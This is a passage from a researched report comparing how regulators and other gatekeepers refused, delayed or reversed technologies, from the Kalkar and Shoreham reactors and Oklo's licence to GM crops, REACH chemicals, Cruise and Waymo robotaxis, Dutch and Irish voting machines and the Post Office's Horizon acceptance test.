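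Belgium and the Netherlands had helped to pay for the Kalkar reactor, and Germany asked them to accept its closure without compensation. *Definitief einde Kalkar*, from the Dutch nuclear energy archive Kernenergie in Nederland, describes an official memo that rated the chances of compensation as close to nil, because a claimant would have to prove that the state had abused its powers. A scrap dealer bought the site in 1995 and turned it into an amusement park.

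### Who made the refusals last

| Plant | Who said no | How they stopped it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | The NRC's licensing board | It refused the operating licence | Delay of nine months |
| Shoreham | Suffolk County, then New York State | They refused to join emergency planning, and the state then bought the plant | Product halt |
| Zwentendorf | Austrian voters | They rejected the plant in a referendum, and a ban followed | Local halt |
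| Kalkar | The state of North Rhine-Westphalia | It withheld the last partial permit | Product halt, then a local halt for breeder reactors |

Shoreham is a product halt because other American plants went on to open, including Seabrook in New Hampshire, which Meadows had named alongside Shoreham as finished and hotly contested. Kalkar is harder to classify because Germany kept running ordinary reactors but ended up with no breeders. In August 1991 it also closed its last one, a small reactor at Karlsruhe whose main purpose had been to prepare for Kalkar. France kept its breeders for the time being.

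Kalkar is also hard to classify as either a regulator's refusal or a separate veto. As the licensing authority, the state was formally the regulator, but it refused against the advice of the federal safety bodies and in line with its own policy on nuclear power. In all three lasting halts, the people who blocked the plant answered to voters and would have gained little if it had opened.

AI Impacts argues that regulators lean towards refusal because they get the blame for approvals that go wrong. These cases complicate that argument, since the NRC licensed Shoreham and eventually Byron, and Germany's federal experts supported Kalkar. But regulators can affect a technology without refusing it. AI Impacts also holds that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

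### Moving the main decision before construction

In 1989 the NRC introduced rules for a combined licence, so that companies would know whether they could operate a plant before paying to build it. The licence gives permission to build and to operate in one decision before construction begins, so the application must contain the complete design and everything specific to the site. When the plant is finished, the NRC checks that it matches the licence, which is a much narrower question than whether the plant should run at all.

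Early decisions would have suited some of these cases better than others. Suffolk County's objection rested on the shape of Long Island, which was as well known in 1965 as in 1983, so the county could have raised it before LILCO poured any concrete. Austria could have voted before 1970. At Byron, however, the doubts were about how well the contractors had supervised the work, which nobody could judge before the work began. Nor could anyone deciding early have taken account of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, which changed what experts and voters thought they knew about reactors. A gate before construction can stop a plant before the company has spent the money to build it, but whoever makes the decision has less information.

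Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1990) summarises a federal appeals court ruling on the new rules. The court held that the law still required the NRC to make a finding after construction and before operation, and to offer a hearing on important issues that had come to light since it granted the licence. The court struck down the part of the rules that left this out and upheld the rest. Congress later wrote the combined licence into law, with a limited right to a hearing at the end.

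The NRC reduced the scope of a costly approval stage with the combined licence, as it did with the emergency planning rule at Shoreham. Companies had a fair complaint, since they had built plants in good faith and then found that an objection from years earlier could still keep the plants from operating. But each change also removed a chance for someone outside the industry to block a plant.

### Oklo: an early refusal and another gatekeeper

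In March 2020, the American company Oklo applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a small reactor it wanted to build at the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research site. The NRC refused the application on 6 January 2022, nearly 22 months later.

The refusal letter, NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), reports that NRC staff found large gaps in the application from the start. They would normally have sent it back, but in June 2020 they accepted it and designed a special two-step review. Oklo would first supply the missing information, which the staff expected to take five months, and the full review would follow. The application was denied over two questions, how Oklo had worked out the worst accident that could credibly happen and which parts of the reactor were essential for safety. Oklo maintained that it needed no specially classified safety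 equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, but it did not give the staff enough detail to check this.

The staff held public meetings, examined Oklo's internal documents and sent formal questions. Oklo asked for a pause in December 2020, submitted two general reports on its methods in July 2021 and revised them in October. The staff concluded that the revisions contained no substantial new information. The NRC (2022) said in a press release that it had made no finding on whether the design was safe and that Oklo was free to apply again. The letter gives the regulator's account, but the sequence of requests and replies suggests that the refusal was not hasty.

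The refusal came before Oklo had built the plant, as the combined licence was meant to ensure. Oklo then sought approval for Aurora from the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power and owns the Idaho site. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reports that the department approved a preliminary safety analysis in June 2026. *In a First for Advanced Nuclear* (Patel, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy was already making the turbine and generator in Germany by then. Oklo is therefore committing money before the last approval, as LILCO did, though on a much smaller scale.

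In July the department also authorised Oklo to load fuel and start up a different reactor, a test facility in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). This authorisation came through a pilot programme for new reactors. Aurora has not yet reached that point. If it does, the 2022 refusal will only have delayed the plant, provided that what is now called Aurora counts as the same product. The department may have received the information that the NRC never got, in which case the first gate worked as intended, or it may have asked for less information.

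The government has meanwhile turned to speeding up the NRC. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to set itself a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding on a new reactor. Oklo's application had a 36-month schedule. When a lapse in federal funding later halted the NRC's normal operations, the agency listed work on the order among the activities that would continue. This suggests that the order is a priority, but it doesn't show whether the NRC now approves more reactors or examines them less carefully.

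Shorter deadlines could make refusals more or less likely. The NRC refused Oklo's application partly because it could not set a reliable review schedule without the missing information. A regulator with half the time has more reason to reject an incomplete application quickly, but less time to find faults in one that looks complete.

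## Did approval rules stop genetically modified crops or hazardous chemicals?

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in the laboratory, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or kills the insects that eat it. By 2015, nearly 90% of American maize was GM, according to Investigate Midwest's *GMO regulatory system primed for makeover* (2015). Farmers in the European Union (EU) are allowed to grow only one type of GM maize. GM farming therefore came close to a halt in Europe while it continued elsewhere, but formal refusals did little to cause this. Refusals also seem to be uncommon under the EU's approval system for hazardous chemicals, where many firms may give up a substance before they would need permission to use it.

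### The American petitions

In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, runs the main approval gate. A developer first grows the crop in field trials, either under a permit or, for lower-risk plants, after notifying the agency. It then petitions APHIS to stop regulating the crop. Until APHIS agrees, the developer has to keep the plants apart from other crops, which makes ordinary farming impractical.

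By July 2008, APHIS had received 113 petitions and approved 73 (65%), according to GAO, the American government's audit office. By September 2013, it had received 145 and approved 96 (66%), according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Genetically engineered (GE) crops incorporate a diverse set of traits* (2014). In 2015, Investigate Midwest reviewed the petitions and found that APHIS had approved about three in four. It had denied none by then, because developers had withdrawn the ones that failed. The agency's own list is consistent with this. APHIS (2008) described it as covering all petitions, "including petitions pending, withdrawn, or approved", without mentioning denials.

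One reason for the lack of denials is that APHIS decides only whether the plant is likely to harm other plants as a pest or disease would. In July 2025 APHIS announced that once it finds no such risk, it has no discretion to keep regulating the crop or to attach conditions. Damage to farmers' exports, for example, can't justify a denial.

Some withdrawn petitions might otherwise have been refused, since a company that expects to lose can withdraw first, as drug companies in Canada usually do. A company can also withdraw because it no longer expects the crop to sell, and the totals don't separate the two reasons. Steve Suppan, an analyst at an advocacy group that often opposes GM crops, told Investigate Midwest that the system was "a deregulatory framework" in which officials took applicants at their word. As with drugs, the low refusal rate isn't enough to establish whether he is right.

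The Environmental Protection Agency must also register any pesticide that a plant produces, and the FDA offers a voluntary consultation on food safety. GAO reports that the FDA had completed 72 consultations by July 2008 and that, in the FDA's experience, no company sold a GM crop before receiving its letter. Companies therefore waited for a letter that the law did not require, perhaps because food manufacturers would not have bought a crop without it.

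Approval rules for crops work only if the trials before approval are well contained, and some crops have got past the rules by accident. GAO counted six cases since 2000 in which stray pollen, mislabelled seed bags or other causes put regulated maize or rice into the food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it. Nobody found any harm to health, but several cases led to expensive recalls and lost exports.

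Courts have delayed crops that APHIS approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deregulating Genetically Engineered Alfalfa and Sugar Beets*, Monsanto petitioned APHIS to approve a weedkiller-tolerant alfalfa in 2004 and a similar sugar beet in 2005. APHIS approved both after a limited environmental review, and opponents sued for a fuller one and won. APHIS approved the alfalfa again in 2011 and the sugar beet again in July 2012. If APHIS is right that it must approve a crop once it has ruled out a pest risk, an environmental review can't change its decision, and future lawsuits of this kind will be harder to win.

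### Did the cost of approval keep other crops away?

A gate that denies nobody could still stop crops if reaching it costs too much. Bringing a new GM crop to market in 2008–2012 took an average of 13.1 years and $136 million, including $35.1 million (26%) for regulatory requirements, according to Hoffman (2022) in *USDA's revised biotechnology regulation's contribution to increasing agricultural sustainability*. Of the 136 petitions that APHIS had granted by then, 109 were for just seven major crops, and 80 were for plants whose only new traits were resistance to weedkillers or insects. Hoffman, who works for APHIS, argues that the old rules kept out less widely grown crops and more varied traits.

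CAST's *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology* (2018) makes a similar complaint on behalf of universities and small firms, which had developed dozens of GM crops. Many of these crops had been through safety testing, but almost none reached the market.

A second procedure at the same agency allows a rough test of this argument. From 2010, developers could send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" letter asking whether the rules covered their plant. Many plants with no genetic material from a plant pest in the finished product were not covered. George, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for a SECURE Future*, compared who used each route.

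| | Petitions | "Am I Regulated?" letters |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions studied | 131 | 170 |
| Different developers | 38 | 66 |
| From large companies | 107 | 29 |
| From small and medium companies | 21 | 86 |
| From universities | 5, including government bodies | 46 |

Far more small developers sent letters in about ten years than filed petitions in thirty, which suggests that the full procedure deterred them. But a letter is easy to send, and sending one doesn't mean a developer has a crop ready to sell. Gene editing, which makes small changes to a plant's own DNA, also became much easier during those years and would have brought in new developers under any rules. George and colleagues conclude that regulation alone didn't determine how varied the crops were.

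APHIS tried to make approval easier in 2020 by exempting plants with changes that ordinary breeding could produce and replacing petitions with a quicker review. A federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024, and APHIS (2025) restored the old ones in June 2025. The petition process is therefore in use again (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Deadlock in the European Union

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU needs a favourable opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientists assess the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft, usually 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the result is "no opinion" and the states vote again in an appeal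 committee. If that vote is also inconclusive, the decision goes back to the Commission.

In January 2017, EU member states voted on three types of insect-resistant maize. Two, 1507 and Bt11, were new to European fields, while the third, MON810, was already on sale and needed its licence renewed. The first committee reached no qualified majority on any of them, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017). FarmingUK reports that the appeal committee then voted 30% in favour and 47% against, with 23% abstaining. DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* reports that the Commission also treated this result as "no opinion", even though more countries had voted against than for.

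According to CAP Reform, the rules then require the Commission to follow EFSA's advice and approve the crop. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president at the time, had promised to review that duty, which made the Commission responsible for approvals that most governments would not support. The Commission did not then approve the two new maizes for growing. MON810 stayed on sale because an existing licence remains valid while its renewal is pending. The effect on each maize therefore depended on whether it had a licence when the deadlock began.

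In 2017, MON810 was the only GM crop licensed for growing in the EU, and it still appears to be. Farmers grow it mainly in Spain. Since 2015, member states have also been able to ban an approved crop from their own territory, and by the time of the vote 19 had excluded these three maizes from some or all of theirs. The Commission had hoped that governments with this right would stop blocking the crops for everyone else, but the 2017 votes suggest that most continued to block them.

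The Commission has been far more willing to end deadlocks over importing GM crops than over growing them, although the voting rules are much the same. It has repeatedly approved GM crops for food and animal feed after inconclusive votes. In June 2025, EFSA gave a favourable opinion on renewing the licence for NK603, a maize that the EU had authorised in 2015 for every normal use except growing, according to a European Parliament summary. European livestock farmers depend on imported feed, so an import ban would be costly, while few European farmers lose much by growing ordinary maize.

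The EU is reducing the number of plants that must go through this process. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants counted as GM and so fell under the same rules. Parliament and the member states agreed on new rules in December 2025, and Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes must still go through risk assessment and authorisation (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). The new rules will apply from about the middle of 2028, two years after they enter into force.

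Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides could not use the simpler route. These traits have dominated American approvals, so the old deadlock can continue for the kind of crop that caused it. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) adds that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route.

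### Britain tested the crops and the maker gave up

Britain, then in the EU, ran one of the largest field tests of GM crops before deciding whether farmers could grow them. The seed industry agreed to hold back commercial planting until the results of these farm-scale trials, which ran from 1999 to 2003, were out. Researchers from public institutes tested beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape, all modified to survive a weedkiller that kills most other plants.

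The trials used about 60 fields for each crop, with the GM crop in one half of each field and a conventional variety in the other, so differences in soil, weather or farmer affected both halves alike. The researchers counted weeds, seeds in the soil, plants at the field edges, and insects and other invertebrates, according to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Farm scale evaluations of herbicide tolerant genetically modified crops*.

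The first results came out in October 2003. Walgate reported in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that the GM halves of beet and oilseed rape fields had less wildlife than the conventional halves, while the GM halves of maize fields had more. The differences came from how farmers used weedkiller rather than from the inserted genes. Farmers killed more weeds in the GM beet and spring rape, which left less food for many insects and for the animals that eat them. GM maize had more wildlife partly because many farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. The comparison therefore made GM maize look better than it would have a few years later.

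In March 2004 the government announced that it would oppose growing the beet and rape in the way the trials had tested. It accepted the maize, on condition that farmers managed it as they had in the trials and that its maker, Bayer CropScience, studied the effect of losing atrazine. Bayer withdrew the maize before the end of the month. It blamed the conditions and the delay, which it said had made the five-year-old variety uneconomic to sell.

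The maize formally passed with conditions, but in practice the product was halted. Britain still had no commercial GM crop twenty years later. Bayer's explanation is plausible, but the company had an interest in blaming the government, and British supermarkets were already avoiding GM ingredients. The trials did improve the decision in one respect, because ministers could judge each crop by its measured effects instead of treating all GM crops the same on the basis of a general argument.

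### India stopped an aubergine that Bangladesh grew

India's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee cleared an insect-resistant aubergine on 14 October 2009. Mahyco, an Indian seed company partly owned by Monsanto, had added a gene from a soil bacterium that made the plant produce a protein toxic to certain caterpillars. India already grew cotton with a gene from the same bacterium, but the aubergine would have been its first genetically modified food crop.

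Accounts differ on whether the committee could have made the final decision. According to BioSpectrum India, the committee had final authority over agricultural products, and the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, took the decision upon himself. But the text of his decision, published as Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal*, quotes the committee as sending its recommendation to the government because the matter was important for national policy. The committee had the legal power to approve the crop but chose not to decide alone.

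Ramesh wrote in Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal* that he had published the expert report behind the recommendation and invited comments until the end of the year. He then held public meetings in seven cities, and about 8,000 people attended, according to The Hindu. In February 2010 he imposed a moratorium for reasons that included disagreement among scientists and opposition from state governments.

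The moratorium was to last until independent studies established the aubergine's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals", wording that Ramesh repeated in an answer to the Parliament of India. Although the moratorium was temporary on paper, Mahyco had no clear way to end it, because the condition named no study, set no deadline and put nobody in charge of deciding when the public was satisfied. The FDA, by contrast, sends a company a list of faults to fix when it refuses a drug.

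Bangladesh had been waiting for India's decision, according to an Indian critic of GM crops quoted in Global Issues' *BIODIVERSITY* (2010). Bangladesh approved aubergines with the same genetic modification in October 2013, and a first group of 20 farmers planted them early the next year. India's decision may have delayed Bangladesh's approval, but it didn't prevent it. Because the two governments reached different decisions about the same inserted gene, it is unlikely that the science alone settled the matter in either country.

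### Wheat buyers said no before the regulators did

Monsanto shelved its weedkiller-tolerant wheat in May 2004, while its petition was still pending at APHIS, and then withdrew the petition. The US totals include it as a withdrawal, but the main pressure came from customers. The United States and Canada export much of their wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe had warned that they might stop buying from any region that grew the GM variety. Grain from different farms mixes in storage and transport, so farmers who never planted it could have lost sales too.

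Bioceres, an Argentine company, developed the first GM wheat to reach farmers, modifying it to tolerate drought. Argentina approved the wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its biggest wheat customer, agreed to import it. This in effect turned the buyers' informal veto into a formal condition that one country could satisfy. Brazil approved imports of the flour in 2021, and Argentina allowed sales in 2022. APHIS cleared the wheat for the United States in 2024.

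Monsanto's decision halted its own variety of GM wheat, which never came to market. For GM wheat as a whole, the decision was part of a delay of almost two decades.

### Hazardous chemicals under REACH

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals since 2007, has a gate for substances that are already in use. The EU puts a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, on an authorisation list and sets a "sunset date". After that date, a company needs permission for each use of the substance. Expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency assess the risks, benefits and alternatives, and the Commission decides after the member states vote.

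A company must stop using a chemical on its sunset date unless it applied for authorisation early enough, in which case it may continue until the Commission decides. A slow decision therefore benefits the company. The law gives the Commission three months to draft its decision after receiving the committees' opinions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, criticised the Commission in October 2024 for taking much longer. The Commission replied that it was not being lenient towards applicants and blamed a large increase in applications, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions* (2025).

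Most decisions on record appear to be grants, with fewer refusals and withdrawals. The Commission's list, as copied by Certifico, an Italian compliance website, gives individual decisions rather than totals. CDX, a service that tracks chemical rules for manufacturers, lists lead chromates and some uses of chromium trioxide among the applications that failed or that companies withdrew. Any refusal rate would depend on what one counted, because an application can cover several uses and many firms, and the Commission can grant it in part. It did so in February 2026 for an Italian firm's use of chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026).

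Supporters of REACH argue that the low number of refusals is a sign of success. Once a substance is on the list, firms that use it know they may have to stop. Those that can switch to something safer do so, because applying is expensive and permission is temporary. Most of the firms that still apply have no good alternative, and the law allows the Commission to approve their applications if the benefits outweigh the risks. On this account, listing causes most of the reduction in use, and the approval process handles the hard cases that remain.

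The argument is reasonable, but lead chromates, which are bright yellow and red pigments, don't fit it well. A manufacturer applied to keep selling them for paints and plastics, and the Commission agreed in 2016. Sweden challenged the decision, arguing that other companies were already selling safer pigments for the same purposes. In 2019 an EU court annulled the permission because the Commission hadn't properly established that there were no suitable alternatives. So at least one firm applied, and at first got permission, even though substitutes were on sale.

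Chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use to plate and protect metal parts, poses a different problem. Firms have replaced it before the gate far less than the substitution argument implies. It causes cancer, but many firms still depend on it and have submitted a large number of applications to keep using it. CDX reports that the Commission has extended many chromium authorisations to July 2030. The Commission has also asked the chemicals agency to draft a general restriction to replace case-by-case permission.

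A fall in applications wouldn't prove that firms had switched to safer chemicals either. A firm can move its plating work outside the EU and import the finished parts, because authorisation covers use of the substance within the EU but not most imported goods. It can also switch to a similar, unlisted chemical that may be just as harmful. To test the argument, researchers would have to find out what the firms that never applied used instead, and whether firms in countries without such a list made the same change.

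## When has a rollout been reversed after it had begun?

Makena's twelve years on sale suggest that withdrawing a product people already use is harder than refusing a new one, but governments have sometimes done it. In October 2023, California took Cruise's robotaxis off its roads 22 days after one dragged an injured pedestrian. Ireland scrapped voting machines it had bought for the whole country, and the Netherlands withdrew machines that about nine in ten of its voters used.

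The British Post Office, by contrast, went ahead with Horizon, its computer system for branch accounts. Horizon failed an acceptance test in August 1999, and the Post Office accepted it less than six weeks later with serious faults unresolved. An older method was still available in all these cases. Horizon differed in that the buyer and the supplier decided between themselves whether to accept it, and the people its errors would harm had no say.

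### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for driverless cars. The first allows testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, if the company has a remote link to the car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with it. The third allows deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing. By default, a company stays at its current stage until it gets the next permit.

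In June 2022, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, it voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides across the city at any hour. City officials had objected because stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. Unlike Suffolk County at Shoreham, the city had no way to block the decision.

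### How Cruise lost its permits

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

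The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds, which include the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise replied that it had shared the video quickly and without being asked, as *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports. A year later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. That report went to a federal agency rather than the DMV, but the admission makes Cruise's earlier denial less credible. Although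 the DMV was independent of Cruise, it relied on the company for much of the evidence.

The suspension moved Cruise back a stage without ending its programme. The company could still test with safety drivers, and the DMV gave it a list of steps for getting its permits back, with no time limit. Cruise nonetheless halted its robotaxis across the United States, including in states where California's order had no force. Federal regulators had also opened an investigation covering as many as 600 vehicles the week before, according to the Washington Examiner's *California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless-car permit over safety concerns* (2023).

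Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and during 2024 the company went back to testing with safety drivers in a few cities. It never regained its driverless permits in California. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop paying for robotaxi development. It cited the time and money needed to build the business, and growing competition.

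The suspension had made both problems worse, since Waymo spent those 14 months expanding without its main American rival. But GM might have kept going if robotaxis had looked closer to profitability. The DMV imposed a delay of unknown length, and GM made it a halt by ending the product, much as Bayer did when it withdrew its maize in Britain.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Robotaxis kept spreading after Cruise left. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counted 14 cities with public service in September, and Herger (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. More than half of the cars were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, judging from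 Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

The Chinese company Baidu reported that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, covered 28 cities worldwide by midyear. In the United States, Amazon's Zoox won a federal exemption from vehicle safety standards over the summer. Bode (2026), a harsh critic of Tesla's owner, writes in *robotaxis* that Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process and that federal regulators are investigating.

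Waymo has had to stop driving on freeways twice. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). California ordered the second stop after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic the next day.

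The DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways from 11 November, five days after the second incident. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran) reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the ban doesn't apply. By early December, Waymo had set no date for resuming them, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

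The May stop was therefore a delay of about two months, and the November stop has not ended. The July return shows the risk of letting a company try again. According to the DMV, Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective actions. But the ban is narrow, and Popa reports that Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

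In China, the largest stop followed a breakdown in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped, many of them on main roads, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Some drivers hit the stationary cars, and passengers on an elevated road waited almost two hours for help. Police reported no injuries, according to AI Incident Database's *Entity*.

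Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day, and the city's transport authority began an investigation. The cars returned in early August, but only to outlying districts, and a user in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu had still not publicly explained what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Baidu used the four months to fix the fault. Regulators responded to the underlying weakness with a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a car to handle a lost connection safely by itself.

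The stop also extended beyond Wuhan. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months and restored it in July.

In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that stopping robotaxis can lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and they believe that many, though not all, would have lived if Congress had passed national rules for driverless cars in 2017. The argument is stronger against keeping all robotaxis off the road than against the suspensions in California, because Waymo kept driving in San Francisco when Cruise stopped, and the DMV left Waymo's city service alone in 2026.

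### Ireland bought voting machines and never used them nationally

Ireland tried electronic voting in three constituencies at the general election of May 2002, using machines made by the Dutch company Nedap and software to count the votes. The government used the machines again in seven constituencies at a referendum that October, then bought about 7,500 of them for nationwide use in June 2004.

Computer scientists and opposition politicians objected that the machines left no paper record to recount. In March 2004, after it had already bought the machines, the government set up an independent Commission on Electronic Voting, chaired by a High Court judge, to examine their secrecy and accuracy.

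The commission reported about six weeks before the elections that it could not recommend the system. Nobody had shown to its satisfaction that the system would work, although it had not found that the system would fail. The software was still changing, so there was no final version to test, and the commission had not been able to examine all of the source code. The licensing board at Byron had refused a licence on similar grounds. The Irish government dropped its plan at once, and voters used paper ballots in June.

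At that point, the rollout could still have been only delayed. In its second report, in 2006, the commission found that the machines would be acceptable with some changes, but that the software for managing the election and counting the votes needed replacing. The government could have paid to replace the software, but it abandoned the project in 2009, during a severe financial crisis, and sold the machines for scrap in 2012 for about €70,000. The project had cost around €54 million.

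Ireland's halt was local, since Brazil and India went on using electronic voting machines. It was also fairly easy, because most Irish voters had never used the machines, election staff still knew how to count paper ballots, and no company or public service depended on the new system.

### The Netherlands gave up machines that most voters used

The Dutch case is a fuller reversal, because about 90% of voters were using Nedap voting machines by 2006. Municipalities had bought the machines over many years, and the interior ministry had approved them after an outside laboratory tested them.

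In October 2006, a campaign group whose name means "We do not trust voting computers" showed on television that Nedap machines had flaws those tests had missed. The group had obtained some of the machines and found that someone with a few minutes alone with one could swap its software chips for ones that moved votes from one party to another. It also made a machine play chess, to show that it was an ordinary computer that would run any program installed on it. The machines also gave off radio signals that could reveal some votes to a listener nearby.

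The intelligence service then tested the machines for these signals. Those from a second manufacturer, Sdu, were much worse than Nedap's and could reveal a vote from tens of metres away. At the end of October, about three weeks before a general election, the government withdrew approval for roughly 1,200 Sdu machines. Amsterdam went back to paper and pencil. Most other municipalities used their Nedap machines with extra security measures.

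An official inquiry concluded in April 2007 that the ministry had lacked technical expertise and relied too heavily on the suppliers. In September, an independent commission recommended that voting leave a paper record that people could check. The government announced it would withdraw the rules under which it had approved the machines. It considered a new system that would print each vote and count the papers electronically, but rejected it in 2008 and returned to hand-marked ballots.

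Paper voting had nearly disappeared, but it was simple enough to bring back. Municipalities needed paper, pencils, ballot boxes and people to count, and the main drawback was a slower result. Campaigners could also demonstrate a security fault in the existing machines on camera, which probably made the decision to return to paper easier to defend than if the dispute had been about small differences in error rates.

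### Horizon failed its test and went ahead

Horizon, built by Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL Pathway, recorded sales at post office counters and produced each branch's cash account, a weekly statement of what the branch had taken in, paid out and still held. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office expected them to make up shortfalls in their accounts with their own money.

The most detailed account of the acceptance decision is the Post Office's closing submission to the public inquiry into what went wrong, made after hearings in 2022. The Post Office had an interest in blaming Fujitsu, but it supports much of its account with contracts, minutes and Fujitsu's own documents.

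The contract sorted faults into high, medium and low severity. Under the original version, Horizon would fail acceptance if it had one unresolved medium fault, and one high or ten medium faults could entitle the customers to cancel. A new contract, signed on 28 July 1999 during a live trial, made acceptance easier. One high fault would still block it, but Horizon could now pass with up to 20 medium faults, provided that no more than ten concerned the same part of the specification and both sides agreed a timetable for fixing them.

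The supplier, Fujitsu, therefore had a good reason to argue that a fault was only of medium severity. Jeremy Folkes, who helped check the system for the Post Office, told the inquiry that Fujitsu seemed more interested in playing down the severity of faults than in fixing them. Payments also depended on how far the rollout had progressed, according to Computer Weekly.

By August, the Post Office rated three faults as high:

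- **Fault 298** made counter computers freeze, and each restart put the counter out of use for about 40 minutes.
- **Fault 218** concerned inadequate training for the people who had to produce the accounts.
- **Fault 376** made cash accounts unreliable. A form signed by a Fujitsu manager on 9 August warned that a subpostmaster might have to answer for an error "produced by system failure rather than human failure".

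Fujitsu rated fault 376 as medium on one version of the form and as low on another two days later. Its commercial director at the time conceded to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that no rating below high was defensible. The Post Office refused to lower its own ratings, and Horizon failed acceptance on 16 August. A later agreement between the two companies confirms that they had agreed Horizon had not achieved acceptance (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

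The contract gave Fujitsu three months to fix the faults and try again. If Horizon failed a second time, the Post Office could cancel. But on 20 August the two sides agreed to hold workshops on the faults and retest only certain parts of the system.

At the last workshop, on 17 September, Fujitsu and the Post Office negotiated how many faulty cash accounts to tolerate. Fujitsu proposed an error rate of no more than 1.5% for four weeks in a row, while the Post Office insisted on 0.6% for six weeks. If each of the network's roughly 18,000 branches produced one account a week, 1.5% would be 270 faulty accounts a week and 0.6% would be 108.

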